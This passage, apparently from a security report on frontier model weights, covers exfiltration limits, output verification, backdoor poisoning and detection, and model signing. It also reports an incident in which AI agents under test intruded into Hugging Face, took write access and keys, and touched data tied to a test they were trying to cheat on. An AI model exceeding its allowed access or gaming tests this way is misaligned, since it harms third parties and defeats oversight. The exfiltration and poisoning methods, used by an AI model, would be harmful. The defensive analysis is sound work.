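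These cases are not a random sample either. We know about LLaMA and Miqu because the people who leaked them posted the files publicly. A spy who copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, which fits what RAND's experts said about state attacks in general. Exposed tokens probably get too much attention, because any security company can scan public files for keys and publish a count, while no comparable scan exists for bribed employees.

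Victims also differ in what they disclose and when. Hugging Face published its account of the July 2026 intrusion within days, while Fireworks took until November to report that its October breach had affected models. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public found out only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. Fireworks needed to tell customers whose data was at stake. A developer that lost only its own weights might not have to tell any customer, and it would have commercial reasons to say nothing.

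Sorting each incident under a single route is also a problem because intrusions often combine several. The Fireworks case involved both misused credentials and a breached supplier. The tally changes depending on which category an analyst chooses, and the published accounts don't give enough detail to decide.

The absence of a confirmed theft from a frontier developer is just as hard to interpret. The defences may have worked so far. Thieves may have had little need to try, since they could distil closed models or download open ones, which Bengio and colleagues put less than a year behind the best closed models. Or someone may have stolen weights without the owner noticing or admitting it. The public record fits all three explanations, but how much a developer should spend on security depends heavily on which is true.

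Exposed keys are worth fixing first, because outsiders find them, intruders use them, and they are easy to revoke. But fixing them would not have prevented the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model, the only complete sets of weights known to have leaked in these cases.

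## Does the size of the weights protect them?

Stealing an access token, a container image or a set of model weights breaches confidentiality, so all three thefts count as information disclosure under STRIDE. The category does not distinguish thefts by volume, but the three differ enormously in size, and a defender can measure how much data leaves a system without knowing who is sending it or how they got in.

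| What the thief copies | Illustrative size | Time to leave under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | 100 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A container image | 1 gigabyte | About 14 minutes |
| Frontier model weights | 2 terabytes | 20 days |

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that current models can have trillions of parameters, which means terabytes of data. A trillion parameters at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. These figures are rough, and the file for a given frontier model could be several times larger or smaller.

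### How an egress limit works

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. In the last row of the table, a 2-terabyte file takes 20 days to leave under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. Without a cap, the same file could leave in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Size alone therefore protects the weights very little. In 2025, criminals stole 570 gigabytes from Red Hat's consulting business.

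The idea of using size this way goes back at least to Ryan Greenblatt's proposal in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), which contrasts "extremely big" weights with the emails and source code that defenders usually have to protect. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used.

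Unlike most of the defences in the container study, a cap still slows a thief who logs in with a valid credential, if the thief cannot change the cap.

A cap only slows a theft, though, and the security team still has to notice and stop it. Suppose the team has a 10% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, independent of the other days. A 20-day theft would then go unnoticed about 12% of the time, and a two-day theft about 81% of the time. *Text compression can help secure model weights* likewise presents egress limits as a way to make theft slow enough for monitoring and response to work.

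The cap also has to be high enough for legitimate traffic. Very little needs to leave a checkpoint store, so its owner can set a strict limit, but serving machines have to send out every answer. If a 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, a cap of 100 gigabytes a day allows roughly 33 million answers, which may be too few for a popular service. In STRIDE's terms, a cap that is too low causes a denial of service.

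Rinberg and Carrell's team suggest compressing the answers so that the cap can be lower. Text generally compresses better than weights do. They used a small language model adapted to the topic to shrink chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size without losing any information.

They also tried a more extreme arrangement, in which the strongest model sends out no text. It only answers ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker model, which then writes the response. On the easier benchmarks, the weaker model solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before. But it solved 19% to 67% when it answered its own questions instead. Much of the gain therefore came from the weaker model checking its own work. The strong model was also given the correct answers, which it would not have in real use.

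### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. These limits restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic if its volume looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls.

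The company expected the limits to eventually be low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed. The report gives neither the limits nor the size of the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the theft would take.

Anthropic reported one immediate benefit from setting limits. Its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect and respond to intrusions. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's accompanying announcement, singles out egress limits as more specific to protecting weights than measures such as two-person approval, which other security-conscious companies also use. The protections as a whole were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically.

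The 2025 report also called egress limits a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which might eventually be necessary. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, by May 2026 early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. But by October it had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some serving systems in isolation "in the near future". It had put less work into physical security to match. The public roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers.

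*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, goes further. It would keep weights in enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, which should hold even if other defences fail. Staff would have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives. The limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the standard lists as an open problem. The proposed network is for training and internal use and has no outside connections, so the standard does not address the hardest case, a model that answers millions of customers.

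### Reasons not to rely on size

The protection depends on how large the weights are compared with normal outbound traffic. In the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a commenter imagined a model of 0.64 terabytes that leaked 128 bytes in each user session. The leak would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion. A reply acknowledged that upload limits only make sense if the total outflow is of a similar scale to the weights, and argued that this was reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. The protection therefore weakens as a model becomes more popular, unless its weights grow too.

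A thief may also be able to compress the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model's weights from months to days. A company that bases its limit on the full size of the file may therefore have much less time to react than it expects. The paper considers three defences: making weights harder to compress, which aims to keep them slow to steal; making them harder to find; and adding forensic watermarks, which help only after a theft.

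Data can also leave without crossing the network. Karvonen notes that a thief could carry a hard drive out of the front door, and a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Size also did not prevent the leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's older model, because the developers had already sent complete copies to people outside their companies.

### Checking the answers that leave

An intruder who controls a serving machine could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. A limit on outgoing data slows this down but does not detect it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) examines how much data could get out this way if the developer also checked the answers.

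They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker controls the serving machine and has an accomplice outside. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and has to hide it in a response. A checker, the "warden", either flags the response or lets it through. The attacker wins if the response gets through and the accomplice recovers every bit.

A warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest response with probability at most α, and if no attacker's chance of winning exceeds 2<sup>−*n*</sup> (the chance of guessing the string blindly) by more than ε. Both numbers must be low for a warden to be good, because one that flagged every response would prevent theft but also block legitimate customers.

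According to Rinberg and Karvonen's team, the defender has two advantages. Weights are large, and a model's work is predictable because it consists of matrix multiplication and text. The attacker's main advantage is that customers expect to use the model an enormous number of times a day.

The check relies on this predictability. A model writes its answer in tokens (words or parts of words, not credentials). It chooses each token partly at random, but a number called a seed fixes the random choices, so a second machine with the same model and seed can repeat them. In the proposed system, a separate verification server reruns a random sample of answers and looks for tokens that the model should not have chosen. Even honest answers sometimes differ from their reruns, because processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. These small differences give an attacker room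 to hide data.

The sample can be fairly small. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, 460 random answers have a 99% chance of including at least one. The server may need many more answers with hidden data to establish that something is wrong. A sample needs about 12,460 answers to have a 99% chance of including 100 that contain hidden data.

The researchers tested the system on four open-weight models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. In the main result, for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could get out to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

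This is an upper limit on how much an attacker could extract with those prompts, not the result of a simulated theft, so a real attacker would probably extract less. However, the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with a higher limit. The models they tested are also much smaller than a frontier model.

The paper reports its false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1 in 100 in the abstract and as 1 in 10,000 in the list of contributions. Even the lower rate causes problems at scale because it applies to each token. At that rate, 250 honest answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight false alarms.

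Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, confirmed the problem. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The team set that paper's detector to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of the honest sequences of 250 answers and missed every sequence from an attacker who did not know the seed. The test was somewhat harsh, because the 2025 paper left each company to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

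Their own monitor combines evidence across answers and has a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as normal traffic stays like the traffic used to calibrate it. It raised none in the tests. It caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. The results were much more mixed for attackers who did know it:

| Model | Attackers caught within 250 answers, at the highest leak rate tested |
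|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% |

The attackers who escaped could leak only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking two terabytes of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, while leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues similarly conclude that such low rates might slow the theft of weights enough but would not protect small secrets. For this kind of theft, then, their size makes weights safer than credentials.

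Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap reports a prototype of this approach that runs on the company's production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic has not published detection or false-alarm rates for the prototype.

#### Routes the 2025 paper assumes away

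The 2025 results apply only if the attacker has no other way to get the weights out. Rinberg and Karvonen's team assume that nobody steals the hardware, uploads the weights from a developer's laptop, or sends information through side channels such as the timing of answers. They also assume that the verification server and its logs are trustworthy, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that no message leaves without a matching user request.

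The paper contradicts itself by assuming in the main text that outside attackers can choose the seed, but saying in an appendix that the guarantees weaken sharply if attackers can influence it. A developer relying on the results would therefore have to generate the seeds itself.

Backups are another important exception. If a thief has already obtained an encrypted backup from a less secure system, they need to steal only the key. The key is a few bytes long, so the size of the weights no longer helps the defender. The paper's recommended defences include keeping such keys in protected hardware and restricting who can restore a backup.

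### When size helps

On this question, the evidence favours starting the threat model from the weights and the attacker. By asking what is unusual about weights, researchers found a defence that the container study does not mention. A team using STRIDE could have listed "information disclosure" as a threat to the checkpoint store without asking how many gigabytes normally leave it.

The advantage depends on several conditions. Even after compression, the weights must be large compared with the traffic a thief could use. The limit on outbound traffic must apply to every network route, and guards must cover the physical routes. Staff must also notice a theft and stop it in the time the limit gives them. These conditions are easiest to meet in a checkpoint store or an isolated training cluster and hardest on machines that serve the public.

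STRIDE is still useful for protecting the limit on outgoing traffic. An intruder can defeat this protection without shrinking the file, either by gaining the right to change the limit (elevation of privilege) or by altering the traffic records (tampering). An analyst who added the limit to the data flow diagram would check for both.

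## What can be checked when the file cannot be read?

An engineer who suspects that someone has altered a container image can run a scanner, which lists the software inside and compares it with public databases of known flaws, though scanners miss some. The engineer may also be able to rebuild the image from source and see whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when testers build them twice under deliberately different conditions.

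Weights are much harder to examine. A program can print every number in the file, but nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will do, and rebuilding them requires repeating the training. This difficulty matters mainly for tampering, because a thief can copy weights without understanding them.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files that runs on the computer of anyone who loads them, or change the model's weights so that it misbehaves under certain conditions. Ordinary security tools can look for malicious code, but they can't detect behaviour stored in the weights.

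### Malicious code in model files

To save a model, a program converts the data in its memory into a file. Some file formats store instructions for rebuilding that data, which the computer follows when it opens the file. Pickle, a format used in the Python programming language, works this way, so an attacker who adds instructions to a pickle file can run code on the computer that opens it.

The risk depends on the file format. The table uses a classification by JFrog, which sells security scanners, and adds safetensors, which Hugging Face designed to replace pickle.

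| Format | When an attacker's changes can take effect |
|---|---|
| Pickle-based formats, including some PyTorch files | When someone loads the model |
| TensorFlow formats | When someone loads the model or uses it |
| GGUF, common for running models on personal computers | When someone uses the model |
| ONNX | When someone uses the model, through a backdoor in its structure |
| Safetensors | Never by running code, though the numbers themselves may be bad |

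A safetensors file consists of a simple header and the raw numbers, so it contains no code to run. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that the format limits the header to 100 megabytes, which stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. In STRIDE's terms, this defends against denial of service. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI arranged an outside audit. It found some imprecise wording in the specification but no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

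A model download can be unsafe even if the weight file is safe. Models usually come with configuration files, and JFrog warns that these can sometimes contain dangerous code too.

#### What scans of public models have found

Hugging Face runs every uploaded file through a malware scanner and also uses scanners from other companies, including Protect AI. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*.

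Most of these issues are probably not attacks. Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog reviewed the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. One was a harmless test file, labelled in its name as a false positive.

JFrog also found real threats that the scanners had missed. When someone loaded one model marked as safe, it fetched a second, malicious model. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had a reason to find fault with the others. But Protect AI's policy of flagging code regardless of intent would produce many alarms about harmless files.

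To see what happens to models after a scanner flags them, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models from Protect AI's database. They found 3,757 of them (22%) in more than 5,000 repositories. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in 449 repositories. Five of those shipped container images with the model inside, so a problem in a model registry can spread directly to a container registry.

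Nguyen and colleagues then analysed how developers used the flagged models, starting from 1,156 Python files. They found no evidence in the recurring patterns they extracted that developers verified where a model came from. JFrog's findings suggest that many of the flagged models may be harmless, so the lack of checks is more worrying than the 22% figure.

The registry analysis also applies well to malicious code in model files. As with container images, an attacker compromises the file in the registry, and the attacker's code gains the rights of whatever program loads it. Scanning, a safer file format and least privilege are again the defences. The scan results are weak evidence about frontier developers, whose internal registries mostly hold models their own staff produced. But a developer that downloads outside models for research or comparison takes on the same risk as anyone else.

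### Behaviour planted in the weights

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, without access to the weights.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Large models train on so much text that even a tiny percentage would be an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

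The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all the sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones received far more clean data. The other half were smaller models trained at half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

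The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 counted as noticeable gibberish, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text.

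The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also used fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model, to make models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Even when they increased the clean examples in the fine-tuning tests from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most.

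These results do not show that 250 documents could compromise a frontier model. The largest model in the study was far smaller than a frontier model, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors planted early survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, but the researchers had not planted those backdoors during the first stage of training.

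The study does reveal a gap in a threat model that follows only the five stages from code repository to serving machines, because none of those stages is a store for training data. An analyst who adds a training data store to the data flow diagram will ask about tampering there, as Mauri and Damiani did for the solar plants. But protecting the store would not help much if the company had filled it with poisoned text from the public web.

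### Looking for a hidden trigger

Microsoft's scanner searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three signs:

- When a trigger appears in a prompt, the model concentrates on it almost independently of the other words.
- Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can reproduce parts of them.
- Incomplete or garbled versions of a trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to guess it exactly.

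The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised and ranks fragments of it as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, when the planted behaviour was a fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. However, with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of raising no false alarms.

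The scanner did less well when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with this behaviour. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft recommends using the scanner only as part of a wider defence.

Other methods may point to a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a word about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would have learned what to suspect but could not have demonstrated the behaviour.

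#### A test on about 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In this test, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. The planted behaviours included complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe and speaking negatively about a particular person.

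Methods that searched for a prompt by gradually adjusting it never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method worked better. It ranked about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

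But a real defender would face a harder task, because they would have to find the trigger and not just recognise it. The researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. For the attack on a particular person, the trigger was any discussion of that person, so there was no secret phrase to find.

Many ordinary candidates also ranked highly because they worked as jailbreaks. To separate these from real triggers, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. Let *B* be a measure of how strongly the model's refusal mechanism, for example, responds to an input *x*, and let θ be the weights. They calculated

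*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

which describes how a small change in the input affects *B*'s sensitivity to the weights. The largest such effect is σ₁, the operator norm of *M*. The score for a candidate *c* compares σ₁ with and without the candidate:

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*)

A low score suggests the candidate makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism. Rejecting candidates with high scores removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the method needs more testing before anyone relies on a particular value.

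Standard ability tests were not much help in detecting the backdoors. The backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those of clean models trained the same way. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such changes, but the defender they imagine has no clean model to compare against.

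A frontier developer is better placed than that defender because it has earlier checkpoints and usually the training data. Hughes and colleagues still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on the model recognising its situation, which would be much harder to search for than a word or phrase.

### Model signing

If a company can't tell whether someone has tampered with its weights by examining them, it can at least check that they haven't changed since a known point. Model signing does this with the same hashes and digital signatures that protect container images. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for it, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025),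 a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends the format and explains the process:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and configuration files. It can hash very large files in portions.
2. It puts the files and their hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature separately from the model files.
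4. Before loading the model, the user's software verifies the signature and checks that the signer is someone the user trusts.
5. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differ, the software should refuse to load the model.

A single signature covers the whole list of files, so nobody can swap one unnoticed. OpenSSF's format also supports short-lived certificates linked to a person's login, which leave no long-term private key for thieves to steal.

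Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It also signs the catalogue's container images, so at least one large registry protects models and containers in much the same way. Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, has tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. These examples concern published models, so they don't show whether frontier developers sign their private checkpoints.

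#### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. If an intruder altered a signed checkpoint in storage, the hashes would no longer match. Google (2025) argues that signing models during training and verifying them before every use would prevent most of the supply-chain compromises it identifies. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a model hub altering a model is true only if users verify the signatures, and Nguyen and colleagues' findings suggest that many developers don't check where their models come from.

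The signature does not prove that the model was sound when the developer signed it. A company that unknowingly trains on poisoned data can produce a model with a backdoor and a valid signature. CoSAI also warns that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, which shortens the time an insider has to do this but does not protect against poisoned data.

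Developers can sign other claims about a model, such as which data they used or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who is responsible for the claim. But a backdoored model can get a normal score, so an honest claim may still give false reassurance. A draft internet standard by Sharif would cover signatures for training data, weights and individual answers, but explicitly excludes methods for verifying behaviour.

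Signing also does not prevent or reveal copying, since a stolen model works just as well without its signature.

### Rebuilding a model to check it

Many people run a quantized model, which stores the weights with less precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. This is a different file from the one the original developer signed, and often a third party made it. The third party can sign it too, but as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest one could also sign a tampered file. To verify the quantized file, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

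Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *Q* is the quantized file and *T* is the conversion. *W* is the original weights, and θ is now the recipe for reducing their precision. *C* is the data used to decide which weights need the most precision, and *M* covers other parts, such as the settings for dividing text into tokens. *E* is the computing environment, including the processor and the compiler, the program that turned the conversion software's code into a form the machine can run. Small differences in how computers round numbers can change *Q* even if everything else is the same.

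In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion under the study's rules. Careless publishers are only partly to blame, because GGUF has no field for describing the computing environment.

The conversions were often repeatable once the researchers had worked out the missing details. For the four repositories they chose, all of which had published the other inputs, the published information alone reproduced none of the main files. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on a common type of processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A developer that quantizes its own models could record these details and run the same check internally.

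Repeating the training is far more difficult. Souly and colleagues could resume training the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia from the halfway point because its creators had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training program. Few public models come with so much information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models even listed their training datasets.

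A frontier developer should have its own records, so the main obstacle is cost. A full check would mean paying for the whole training run again, and the same rounding differences might keep the new weights from matching exactly even if nobody had tampered with anything. Repeating a short part of the run from a saved checkpoint would be much cheaper but would verify only that part.

Comparing the stored weights with a perfect rebuild would reveal changes made after training. It would miss a backdoor created by poisoned training data, because the rebuilt model would have the same backdoor and the two files would match.

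## Can a copy be noticed, limited or undone?

Copying a checkpoint leaves the file and its hash unchanged, so a hash check can detect alteration but not copying. This is what people mean when they say that thieves can copy weights without a trace. But a thief has to open the weights and move them somewhere, and the systems around the file may record either step.

### What a copy leaves behind

Whether a copy leaves a record depends on how it is made. Downloading a checkpoint through the store's normal interface leaves an entry in its access log, if the owner keeps one. A transfer over the network adds to outgoing traffic, so egress limits can help. Other routes may avoid both. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a published attack in which someone with physical access to a server observes data on its way to the processors. The attack leaves no detectable trace in the system's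 logs, because the observer needs no software on the machine. The observer still has to get into the building, so door records or cameras might show that they were there.

In STRIDE, a missing or unreliable record is a repudiation problem, and the defence is a log that an intruder can't change. The threats to logs that Wong and colleagues listed for container hosts also apply to a checkpoint store. Owners can reduce the risk by sending each log entry to a separate system where the store's administrators can't edit it.

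Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. It identifies an account, so theft by an employee looks the same as theft by someone using that employee's stolen password. Opening the weights is also part of normal work, since serving machines load them each time they start and researchers compare checkpoints.

The less reliable a log is, the less a lack of suspicious entries should reassure a security team. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder copied the weights, and expects its logs to reveal 80% of such thefts. If it finds nothing, the chance of a theft falls to about 5%. If the intruder may have tampered with the logs, so that they would reveal only 20% of thefts, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 17%.

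### The Hugging Face disclosure as a test

Hugging Face's public statements about the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents under test at OpenAI show that an investigation can confirm integrity while secrecy is still in doubt. On July 16, Hugging Face reported that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean, but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected any partner or customer data.

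The company did not explain how it checked the images, but the usual method is to compare a hash of the current file with a trusted hash from before the break-in. The investigator doesn't have to know what the intruder did in between. No similar test can show whether someone copied a file, because copying doesn't change it. Investigators have to reconstruct what happened and consider every way the data could have left.

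The integrity check can also fail, because an intruder who can change the trusted record can make an altered file look clean. This was a concern at Hugging Face, where the agents had obtained write permissions and accessed a small set of source-code repositories, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company found no unauthorised change to the code, and no altered image or package that had gone out to users.

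On July 27, eleven days after the first notice, the company reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat on. The agents had also read some records of searches, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Hugging Face reached this conclusion partly through luck. Its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, largely from the agents' own logs, which they retrieved from an outside machine while stopping the intrusion. They then matched those logs against the company's. Few victims can expect to obtain the intruder's records. The investigators deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material, and the total includes only the actions they recovered.

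Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its internal database on the machines it examined, but Dubach similarly points out that this doesn't show that no data was taken. The agents had also accessed a stored object containing 136 keys. The company repaired some of the damage by revoking the affected credentials and rebuilding the compromised machines, but neither step would have recovered private weights if they had been among the stolen data.

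### What an owner can recover

The table compares what an owner can do after four kinds of incident.

| Incident | What the owner can do | What the intruder may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Revoke it and issue a new one | Anything already copied with it |
| Altered container image | Replace it with a clean version | Data that the altered image exposed while it ran |
| Stolen source code | Replace any keys in it and fix the flaws it reveals | The code and the methods in it |
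| Stolen weights | Close the way in and train a new model | A working copy of the model |

Revoking a stolen credential stops the thief from using it again but does not take back any files the thief has already copied. If those files include weights, the owner may regain full control of the account while the thief still has the model.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. It lists steps an AI company might take after an incident, including retraining a model, cutting off access to its interface and going back to a checkpoint known to be safe. These three act on the company's own systems, so they can repair a tampered model but don't affect a copy that someone else holds. Gekker and colleagues say that model theft is one of several kinds of AI incident that lack a clear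 method of detection, attribution or remedy.

A thief doesn't get the developer's later improvements, and the stolen copy loses commercial value as better models become available. But if the model can help someone do serious harm, it can still do so after the developer has replaced it.

### How far stolen source code is a precedent

Like model weights, source code cannot be revoked once it is stolen. After the leaks at Nissan and Mercedes-Benz, the developers could not take back what outsiders had learned. Companies therefore faced permanent loss long before they had model weights, and a security team that has planned for stolen code has already faced part of the problem.

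Stolen weights take less work to use than the stolen code of a large online service. That code usually depends on databases, other programs and the engineers who understand it, so a thief learns how the service works but may struggle to run a rival. Weights already contain the result of training, so a thief with suitable processors and the model's architecture can use them as they are.

This difference is one of degree. Some source code is easy to build and run, and people have copied finished software illegally for decades. In some ways, a pirated program is more like stolen weights than leaked code is, because it also works straight away and the seller can't recall it.

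The second difference is that someone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with weapons, and much of the effect of this training is stored in the weights. Research cited by Gekker and colleagues found that further training on relatively few examples can remove these refusals while leaving the model's abilities intact. The holder can then give this permanently unrestricted version to others. A user who tricks a hosted model into a harmful answer, by contrast, has to work through the company's interface, where the company can block the trick or close the account.

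Anyone with a program's source code can delete its licence check, much as anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. Deleting the check usually costs the seller money, but removing the refusals may put the public at risk. The analysis of code theft covers the owner's loss fairly well but leaves out most of the danger to the public.

### Encryption in storage and in use

An owner can't recall a stolen copy, so the best remedy would make it useless. Encryption does this as long as the thief lacks the key. The RAND guide for organisations that use AI recommends encrypting weights from the time they are generated, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and using encryption built into the storage hardware.

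Encryption also offers the nearest thing to revoking stolen weights. After a theft of the encrypted file, the owner can encrypt the original again with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, which should leave the stolen file unreadable. This works only if the thief never had the old key or access to the decrypted weights. The extra work is ordinary, mainly managing keys and not losing one that is still needed. RAND's guide doesn't measure how many thefts encryption would prevent.

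Encryption stops protecting the weights when serving software decrypts them and loads them into the memory of the GPUs, the processors that run the model. Jain and colleagues point out that this memory is an unusually steady target, because the weights stay there unchanged while the model answers millions of requests. Many developers also rent these machines, so they control the software but not the building, the cables or the neighbouring computers.

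#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it by processing it in an isolated area of the hardware, which other programs and even the cloud company's administrators should not be able to read. A check called attestation lets an outside party verify which code is running there, so the owner can release the key to the weights only after the machine passes.

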